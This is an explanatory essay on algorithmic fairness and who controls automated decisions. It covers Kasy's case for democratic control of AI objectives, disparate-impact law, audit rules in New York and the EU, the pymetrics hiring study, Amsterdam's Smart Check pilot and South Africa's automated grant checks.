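Kasy and Abebe suggest that implied weights are one measure of people's effective social power. That interpretation requires several further assumptions, the first being that the decision-maker knew what the treatment would do. Suppose the official who treated only type b cared equally about everyone but had the effects backwards, expecting b to gain 2 and a to gain 0.5. The implied weights would then make an error look like favouritism. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest that officials who dislike the implied weights could change the rule. Errors are plausible in the Mexican case, because officials designed the score to identify poor households, which may not be the ones that gain most.

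A fixed rule also gives only bounds on the weights. When the agency treats only b, the weight on b could be 2.1 or 200. Björkegren and colleagues could give single figures because they had a full ranking and made assumptions about the form of the weights and the errors. Most employers and courts leave a record of yes-or-no decisions, which contains less information than a ranking.

Even an exact weight shows only whom a rule favours, not how that came about. A hospital that treats unconscious patients first gives a high implied weight to people who have no influence over the hospital. Larger families had a higher weight in Mexico, but we cannot tell from the ranking whether they had campaigned for it, whether officials sympathised with them, or whether the weight was a by-product of a formula for predicting poverty.

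The conditions also leave out the decision-maker. They cover applicants' outcomes but not the employer's profit, although the employer has the most power over those outcomes. Björkegren and colleagues note that their method needs changing for private employers, who may hire the people who will perform best instead of those who would gain most from the job.

One way to fill the gap is to give a pound of profit a weight of 1 and compare it with the weight the firm gives a pound for the applicant. Suppose hiring someone would lose the firm £1,000 but raise that person's income by £30,000. If the firm refuses, the implied weight on the applicant is at most 1,000/30,000, so a pound for the applicant counts for no more than about three pence of profit. A firm that always maximises profit would refuse however small the loss, so its decisions are consistent with a weight of zero on every applicant.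 This comparison comes closer to measuring power, but it does not explain where the firm's power comes from.

### The resources behind an algorithm

*The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy 2024) calls for democratic control of algorithms and data, and Kasy's book *The Means of Prediction* develops the case. Kasy defines artificial intelligence as automated decision-making that maximises a measurable reward, so somebody has to choose the reward. Kasy argues that in a capitalist society the owners of capital usually choose it, because they control the data, computing power, expertise and energy that the system needs. Kasy calls these resources the *means of prediction*, after Marx's means of production.

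Computing power and energy favour large firms because improving models by making them larger is expensive. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) cites a formula that Google DeepMind researchers fitted to language models. The formula implies that doubling a model's size removes only about a fifth of the prediction error that depends on size. A developer that relies on scale to stay ahead must therefore pay for many doublings, which few organisations can afford. Expertise does not favour large firms in the same way, because skilled engineers are hard to replace and can bargain with their employers.

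Kasy considers personal data the most important resource for contested decisions about individuals. Privacy laws let people withhold their own data, but this gives them little control over what an algorithm does to them. Suppose 10,000 volunteers let a health insurer study their records, under a guarantee that nobody can tell from the results who took part. The insurer learns that people with some publicly visible trait often develop a costly disease, and it then refuses to insure anyone with that trait, including people who never shared their data. This does not violate the guarantee. Economists call such effects on third parties *data externalities*, and Kasy concludes from them that people have to govern data collectively.

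In the book's chapter on fairness, Kasy repeats the objection that the usual tests for bias detect only lost profit, and adds that auditors should ask whose objective an algorithm serves. The next chapter is about the right to an explanation. If the company in Kasy's promotion story explained its decision about Lakisha, she would learn that it expected her to have children. Kasy would rather institutions explained the objective of the whole system, which would give Lakisha and her colleagues a reason to dispute that objective.

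### Panels chosen by lot and delegated votes

Kasy's remedy is to give the people affected by an algorithm a say in its objective. Kasy argues that this change has to come from people with some leverage over the companies that employ the engineers, such as unions, consumers, journalists, judges and legislators. Teaching ethics to the engineers will not achieve it, because their employers still have to make a profit.

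In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality, Kasy proposed that the law require anyone who runs an automated decision system to disclose what the system maximises. A council of randomly chosen citizens would then debate that objective and might have the power to change it. Kasy's precedent is Ireland, where 100 people met for a year to discuss subjects such as abortion and marriage equality and recommended more liberal laws. The Irish panel only made recommendations, so it is a weaker precedent for a council that could bind a company.

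Kasy also suggests *liquid democracy*, in which people can vote on an issue themselves or delegate their vote to anyone they trust, who may delegate it further. For example, a parent could vote on the goals of a school's admissions algorithm but delegate their vote on police software to a neighbour who has studied it.

The book does not plan these institutions in detail, and some of the gaps matter for fairness. Somebody has to decide who counts as affected. A council of defendants might set a different goal for bail than a council of all the county's residents, which would include victims of crime. A majority could also choose an objective that harms a minority. If a tenth of a town's residents belong to a minority, a random council of 100 will contain about ten of them, and the other ninety can outvote them. Democratic control would therefore still need rules against discrimination.

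Disclosure is the more practical step, but an institution could disclose a respectable goal and pursue another. Implied welfare weights could help detect this, despite their weaknesses. A council that knew the effects of a treatment could compare the institution's stated objective with the weights implied by its actual decisions, and ask the institution to explain any difference.

### Reviews of the book

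In a 2026 review quoted on the publisher's page for Kasy's book, the economist David Autor calls the shift from conflicts between humans and machines to conflicts among humans "plain, forceful, and almost self-evidently correct". In *Oxford-Ökonom*, a review for a German economics magazine, Hauser (2026) praises the book's methodical clarity but thinks it falls short as a critique of power.

Even a sympathetic reader may ask whether the argument is specific to AI. Every firm chooses its own objective, and Becker's prejudiced employer discriminated without a computer. People who dislike a bakery's bread can buy from another, but job applicants and defendants cannot switch in this way because they are not the customers of the algorithm that scores them. They could not switch when managers and judges decided without an algorithm either, for the same reason.

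The part of Kasy's case most specific to AI concerns data. Kasy compares AI companies' use of text and other work from the internet with the enclosure of common land in Britain, when landowners took private control of fields that others had used. The comparison fits language models trained on the writing of many people better than it fits a hiring algorithm that an employer trains on its own personnel records. For that employer, the argument is mainly a general one about corporate power, although an algorithm requires the firm to write down its objective, which makes the objective easier to challenge.

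One of Tao's two criticisms in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk* (2026) is that knowing an algorithm's objective may not reveal what the algorithm does. A system that predicts exam results may rely on accidental correlations, and even engineers who can inspect every number in a large neural network may be unable to explain a particular decision. A citizens' council could approve a sensible objective and still get results it did not intend. Even if Kasy is right that the objective is usually the source of controversy, such errors may not be rare, so a council would also need auditors to test the system's decisions.

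Tao also objects that the book mostly concerns prediction, while AI development increasingly centres on systems that generate text and images or act on their own. These systems can produce personalised misinformation and persuasive political messages, and so influence citizens before they meet to decide anything. In the 2026 brief, Kasy extends the argument to language models, noting that the models' owners can build in their own values when training on human feedback. This addresses who controls the models, but not Tao's worry that the models may weaken the public debate on which Kasy's remedy depends.

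### Equality as a relation between people

The 2022 hiring paper *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* locates power elsewhere and takes its idea of relational equality from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. She argued in 1999 that equality is primarily about ending oppression and letting people deal with each other as equals. On this view, the distribution of goods still matters, partly because it affects how people relate to one another.

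In the paper's model, one firm and one job candidate each lose 1 if they have no deal. The firm offers a wage between 0 and 3. If the candidate accepts, the firm receives 2 minus the wage and the candidate receives the wage minus 1. If the candidate refuses, both take whatever the wider job market offers.

Suppose the market would pay the candidate 1.5, but the candidate and the firm both believe it would pay only 0.5. The firm offers 0.5 and the candidate accepts, leaving the candidate with −0.5 and the firm with 1.5. Because the candidate never tests the market, neither side discovers the mistake. Game theorists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which players' beliefs have to be right only about events that actually happen. If both sides had believed that the market would pay 1.5, the firm could have offered that, and each would have gained 0.5.

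| Shared belief about the candidate's other options | Wage | Candidate's gain | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Good (1.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The paper calls an equilibrium *blatantly unfair* if one player gains nothing or loses, even though another equilibrium would have given both players a positive gain. It proves that a firm can satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds, individual fairness or counterfactual fairness and still produce such a result. Whether the result is unfair also depends on what the candidate knows. If the candidate had known the market wage, they would have refused the same offer of 0.5 and come to no harm.

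This definition depends on where zero lies, so somebody has to decide which jobs are acceptable. In the first row of the table, the firm's advantage comes from a belief that the candidate has nowhere else to go. Control of Kasy's four resources does not explain the difference between the two rows, because the firm wants profit in both and may have the same data and computers.

Kasy's councils would serve relational equality in one respect, by requiring companies to justify their objectives to the people affected. In the model, though, disclosing the objective would not help the candidate, who already knows that the firm wants profit, but information about what other firms pay might help.

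## 2021 to 2026: what agencies and the law measure

Kasy and Abebe want researchers to measure how an algorithm affects inequality and to ask who chose its objective. Courts, regulators and city governments rarely do either. Most compare how often an institution selects people from each group or makes mistakes about them, and many accept a gap if differences in merit explain it. Amsterdam went further by asking welfare recipients about a fraud-detection algorithm before testing it, and a South African court examined what the government wanted its automated checks on grant applicants to achieve.

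### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of one of these traits, and it is illegal even when it is profitable. A car dealer who hires only White salespeople to please customers therefore breaks the law, although the dealer does not discriminate by Becker's measure.

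*Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but shuts out one group more than another. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971, and Congress added it to Title VII in 1991. The worker must show that a practice causes a substantial gap in selection rates. The employer can answer that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The worker can still win by identifying a practice that would serve the employer equally well with a smaller gap and showing that the employer refuses to adopt it.

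If the employer hires only certificate holders, the ratio between the two groups' hiring rates is 0.64. This is below the four-fifths mark, so a rejected worker can use it as evidence of a gap without any reference to merit. The employer can then defend its rule on merit by showing that 68 per cent of the people it hired are productive, against 12 per cent of those it turned away. But suppose a work-sample test would also find 56 productive workers among 82 hires, with 37 of the 82 coming from group 1. The ratio would then be 0.82, and an employer that refused to switch to the test could lose the case.

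Kasy and Abebe's objection to merit applies to the business-necessity defence. If the employer had perfect foresight, its ratio would fall to 0.4, but its defence would be stronger because no other practice could find the same workers with a smaller gap. The defence does not cover every profitable practice, though, because the practice must be related to the job.

### The legal risk of separate thresholds

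Hardt et al., Corbett-Davies et al. and Rambachan et al. all derived decision rules with a different threshold for each group. Such a rule is probably illegal in American hiring. The 1991 amendments forbid employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and a hiring algorithm's score probably counts as such a test.

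Universities have little more freedom. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so the university that rejected John in Kasy's example would struggle to defend its cut-offs in the United States. Employers also take a legal risk if they discard a test after seeing the results. New Haven, Connecticut, did this when an exam would have given nearly all of its fire department's promotions to White candidates. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

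Some vendors therefore reduce the gap while building the model, and the finished model applies one rule to everyone. This is legally safer, but it might not survive a challenge because the builder still chose the model with race in mind. It can also misrank people, a risk Rambachan and colleagues found in models that cannot use group membership.

Narayanan recalls that in 2017 the researcher Solon Barocas warned that many fairness interventions might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people recognised this. Narayanan thinks presenting redistribution as a technical correction only postpones the political argument, because somebody still has to decide how large a correction to make.

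### The executive order of April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces Title VII, decided to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding.

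An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) describes the order's effect on future employment policy as unclear. Meanwhile, an employer with a large gap in selection rates has less reason to fear a federal investigation, and so less reason to look for a practice with a smaller gap.

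Private lawsuits continue. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used its screening tools. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. The judge has ruled that federal law can treat Workday as an employer, because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). In June 2026 the judge was still considering whether the company could also be liable under California law.

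### Audit duties in New York and the European Union

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. Employers who screen candidates with automated tools must commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' rates and doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool predicts job performance. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found this discretion limited the law's effect.

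The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates *high-risk* systems, including those that employers use to recruit staff and those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Providers must assess whether their systems conform to the Act. Some organisations that use these systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights, describing the groups affected, the risks to them, and how people can seek redress. This assessment is closer to Kasy and Abebe's question about consequences than New York's comparison of selection rates is. But the Act does not specify which fairness criterion to use or how large a gap is acceptable.

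The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Later that month, *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) reported that a political agreement had postponed them while officials complete standards and guidance.

### Four million job applications

Bommasani and colleagues had unusual access to a hiring tool made by pymetrics, which already checked it for bias. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. Merit, M, therefore means resembling people the employer has already hired. The model recommends anyone who scores above 0.5, and employers are very unlikely to consider the rest.

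The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all the positions and found no gap large enough to prompt an investigation. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from pooled data, then tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing *adverse impact* if the ratio of selection rates was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for testing many positions at once.

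| Quantity | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Ratio to the White rate of 58.3% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

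Pooling can hide a gap when a group does better in some jobs and worse in others. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for a warehouse job, and another 100 of each apply for a finance job. A tool recommends 70 Black and 60 White applicants for the warehouse job, and 45 Black and 60 White applicants for the finance job. The pooled rates are 57.5 and 60 per cent, a ratio of 0.96, but in finance alone the ratio is 0.75. American guidelines call for assessing discrimination job by job, but New York's guidance appears to let an auditor merge data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham that the employer, not the vendor, bears the legal risk.

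The study also found that the tool tended to reject the same people repeatedly. Among applicants to four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation, and among applicants to ten, 4 per cent received none. Both figures are higher than they would be if each decision were independent. For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every employer rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce.

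The researchers then had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 models. Every applicant would have passed at least 52 of them. But to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, an applicant would have had to apply for 25 positions, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Comparing groups would not reveal this harm, because it falls on individuals of every race.

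*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions how much it matters whether employers share one algorithm or use many. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without work either way. That is right about the total in a single round of hiring, but it leaves open whether the same ten people lose in every round, which matters because long unemployment does more damage than a short spell.

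The evidence is limited because about 60 per cent of applicants did not report their race, only one vendor took part, and game-based tests may work differently from résumé-screening software. Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not tell whether the people every model rejected were weak candidates, or whether a less discriminatory tool would have served the employers as well. A court would need to answer the second question to decide whether the adverse impact was illegal.

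### Whether the tool works and whether people can appeal

Narayanan thinks the lack of evidence that hiring tools predict job performance is a bigger problem than bias. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors test whether its tool predicts performance. Journalists who tested one video-interview product, Retorio, found that it gave the same recording a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

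A useless tool can easily pass a bias audit. A lottery that recommended half of all applicants would satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds, and would score a perfect 1 on New York's measure. Narayanan thinks useless hiring tools do harm anyway, because they make people perform for a machine to get a job. Employers use them mostly for low-paid work such as retail and call centres, so the burden falls on poorer applicants, which an audit of a single tool would not reveal either.

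Narayanan argues that employers adopt these tools because they do not know how to hire well, and that fixing a tool's bias leaves that problem in place. Narayanan calls such fixes "a bandage for a bandage" but concedes that nobody has shown whether small improvements delay larger reforms. Public pressure over bias has had some success, as when Amazon dropped a résumé screener that disadvantaged women.

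Many other injustices arise because people cannot see, correct or appeal a decision. Narayanan argues that institutions resist giving people those rights because appeals require staff, and saving staff is a main reason for automating. Other disputes are political. In 2016 Amazon chose where to offer free same-day delivery based on cost, and White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a qualifying neighbourhood. Narayanan would leave the question of how far a company should compensate for historical segregation to democratic politics, not to scholars who propose definitions of fairness.

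### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare algorithm for both bias and performance. Dutch authorities had good reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design a model, Smart Check, to do the first screening instead of caseworkers. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data.

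Smart Check used 15 features, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. It flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports gives four comparisons for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
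| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

As with COMPAS, which group the model treated worse depends on the denominator. Among flagged people, the model was wrong more often about Dutch applicants, but by the other measures it treated non-Dutch applicants worse. The city chose to equalise the third measure, the *false positive share*, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the second measure, which corresponds to predictive parity, as too focused on the model's efficiency.

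The city's chosen measure is practical because calculating it requires checking only the people the model flags. Its weakness is that it can be equal for two groups while innocent people in one group face a higher risk of being flagged. The figures in the table imply that 47 per cent of Dutch and 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants needed investigating. If the false positive share were 15 per cent in both groups, the model would wrongly flag about 28 per cent of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 37 per cent of the non-Dutch ones.

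The developers tried to reduce the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants had needed investigating. If each of those 60 cases counts as 5/6 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western cases as 5/4, the rate among non-Western applicants becomes 50 per cent. Reversing the weights for Western applicants gives the same rate, so the model no longer learns to associate non-Western applicants' features with errors. On the city's test applications, the reweighting almost eliminated the gap between the two groups. But it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and the model's bias against full-time parents grew.

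The city then used the new model on live applications for about three months in 2023. (The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.) The table shows which people each process was more likely to flag wrongly.

| Process | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western, nearly twice as likely | Men, by 14% |
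| Reweighted model, in testing | Western and non-Western almost equal | City made no correction |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot also led to more investigations, and those were hardly more likely to find a problem than the caseworkers' had been. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The model had completely replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Assigning applications to one or the other at random would have allowed a comparison.

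The people the system would assess had opposed it from the start. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how officials presented the plan in 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the city to use fewer features and to drop age. In March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

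The city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. The council could influence which features the model used but not whether the city automated the search for errors. By Kasy's standard, the council had a voice but no control. The city eventually stopped because of the pilot's results, not the council's objection.

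### Automated grant checks in South Africa

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults without work during the pandemic. It paid R350 a month at first and R370, about $23, from April 2024. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and the South African Social Security Agency checked applicants' means by searching government databases and asking banks about deposits into their accounts. That month, applications fell from more than 15.8 million to about 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The new rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the change in procedure does not account for the whole fall. A later settlement raised the limit to R624.

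The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules. In January 2025, High Court judge Twala (2025) found in *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* that the rules unlawfully excluded people entitled to the grant. Many poor people have no smartphone or internet access, and applicants for other grants could get help at an office. Both sides accepted that the databases contained outdated records. The bank check counted every deposit as income, whatever it was for.

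Suppose Thandi earns nothing, but her sister pays R700 into her account for their mother's medicine. The deposit is above R624, so the bank check classifies Thandi as having enough to live on. If the bank and database checks gave different results, the bank check prevailed. She can appeal, but the regulations forbid her to submit evidence she did not include in her application, and the online form did not let her upload any. The government conceded in court that this appeal process was too narrow.

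The government had argued that ignoring irregular payments would add as much as R60 billion a year to the programme's cost. Twala accepted that a programme on this scale needs safeguards against fraud, but concluded that the government was using inaccurate checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The court therefore judged the government's objective as well as the errors. Comparing error rates by race or sex might not have revealed the problem, because the checks could have wrongly excluded every group equally often. The applicants mainly complained that the state had denied them something the constitution promised, and they did not have to show that another group had received it.

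The court required the government to let people submit new evidence on appeal and to deal with late payments, according to Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025). The government must also plan to raise the grant and the income limit over time, according to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026). The government appealed, which suspended the ruling. It can keep expanding its digital checks in the meantime, according to Daily Maverick (2026). Documents obtained by the campaign group Open Secrets show that the agency has contracted six banks to means-test applicants.

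The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. According to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, the state's lawyer argued that human review of about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis". The lawyer admitted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people but said they could appeal and have their information corrected. Appeals are a weak remedy while the rules bar new evidence. The argument about scale is stronger, but automating the decisions does not require the state to count a gift or a loan as income. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley reads the case as a call to monitor automated decisions, not to ban them.

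### The power test

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that auditors usually arrive after an institution has chosen its objective, and so may certify an unequal policy. They call this *bias laundering*. It need not involve any deceit, because an auditor can check honestly how well a hospital algorithm predicts cost without asking whether it should predict need. They propose adding a *power test* to existing audits, with four questions:

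- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the computers, and could the institution change supplier?
- Who gains, and who bears the errors, delays and costs of appealing?
- Who can contest a decision, and can they reach a person with the authority to correct it?

The questions cover most of what went wrong in South Africa. The government saved money while applicants bore the consequences of errors, private banks ran part of the test, and appeals could not correct a mistaken record. Amsterdam had documented its objective and disclosed its model, but the Participation Council could not veto the project. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected people to have standing to influence the objective before an institution deploys a system.

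They would add the test to impact assessments and purchasing rules instead of creating a new regulator. That makes it easy to adopt, but most of the questions require disclosure, and no answer would automatically stop a system. A government could openly state that it wants to spend less on grants and still proceed. In South Africa, challenging that goal required a constitutional right and a court.

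### Matching the method to the question

None of the laws or audits described here requires anyone to estimate how a system changes the distribution of income, health or liberty. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows why this matters for agencies that ration help by need. In the paper, an agency sorts people into ranked categories and serves the highest category first, treating everyone within a category alike. Suppose two groups have 100 members each. The most urgent category contains 2 people from group 0 and 18 from group 1, and the next contains 38 and 42. With 100 places, the agency helps 40 per cent of group 0 and 60 per cent of group 1. With 20 places, it helps 2 per cent and 18 per cent. The gap between the two rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16, but their ratio grows from 1.5 to 9. An auditor has to choose which of these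 measures to report, and may still decide that the ranking is right because group 1's need is greater.

A score's effect also depends on how people use it. Narayanan cites research from Kentucky, where risk scores benefited White defendants more than Black defendants because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban areas did. A trial that followed defendants could detect this difference, which an audit of the scores alone would have missed.

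One difficulty with deliberation is choosing whom to ask. A survey described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that people who do not receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A council drawn by lot from the whole population could therefore misjudge what recipients want. Offering a right of appeal raised trust only slightly.

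| Method | Question it answers | Data it needs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-rate audit | Does the institution treat people of equal merit alike, whatever their group? | Group, decision and merit, including the merit of people it turned away | Whether merit is the right standard, or how errors change people's lives |
| Outcome test | Does the institution demand better prospects from one group than from another? | Group and merit of the people it treated | Accurate statistical discrimination; it can also mistake a difference in averages for prejudice |
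| Distributional audit | How would another algorithm change inequality or welfare? | Features, decisions and outcomes for treated and untreated people, plus a chosen measure of welfare | Who chose the objective, or whether a particular person suffered discrimination |
| Randomised trial | What does introducing the system cause? | Cases assigned by lottery, followed by a record of outcomes | Whether the effects are acceptable, or whether they would last or hold elsewhere |
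| Public deliberation | Which objective, if any, do people accept after discussing it? | A panel that includes the people affected, and evidence about the system's likely effects | Whether the system achieves that objective, or whether a majority has overlooked a minority's rights |
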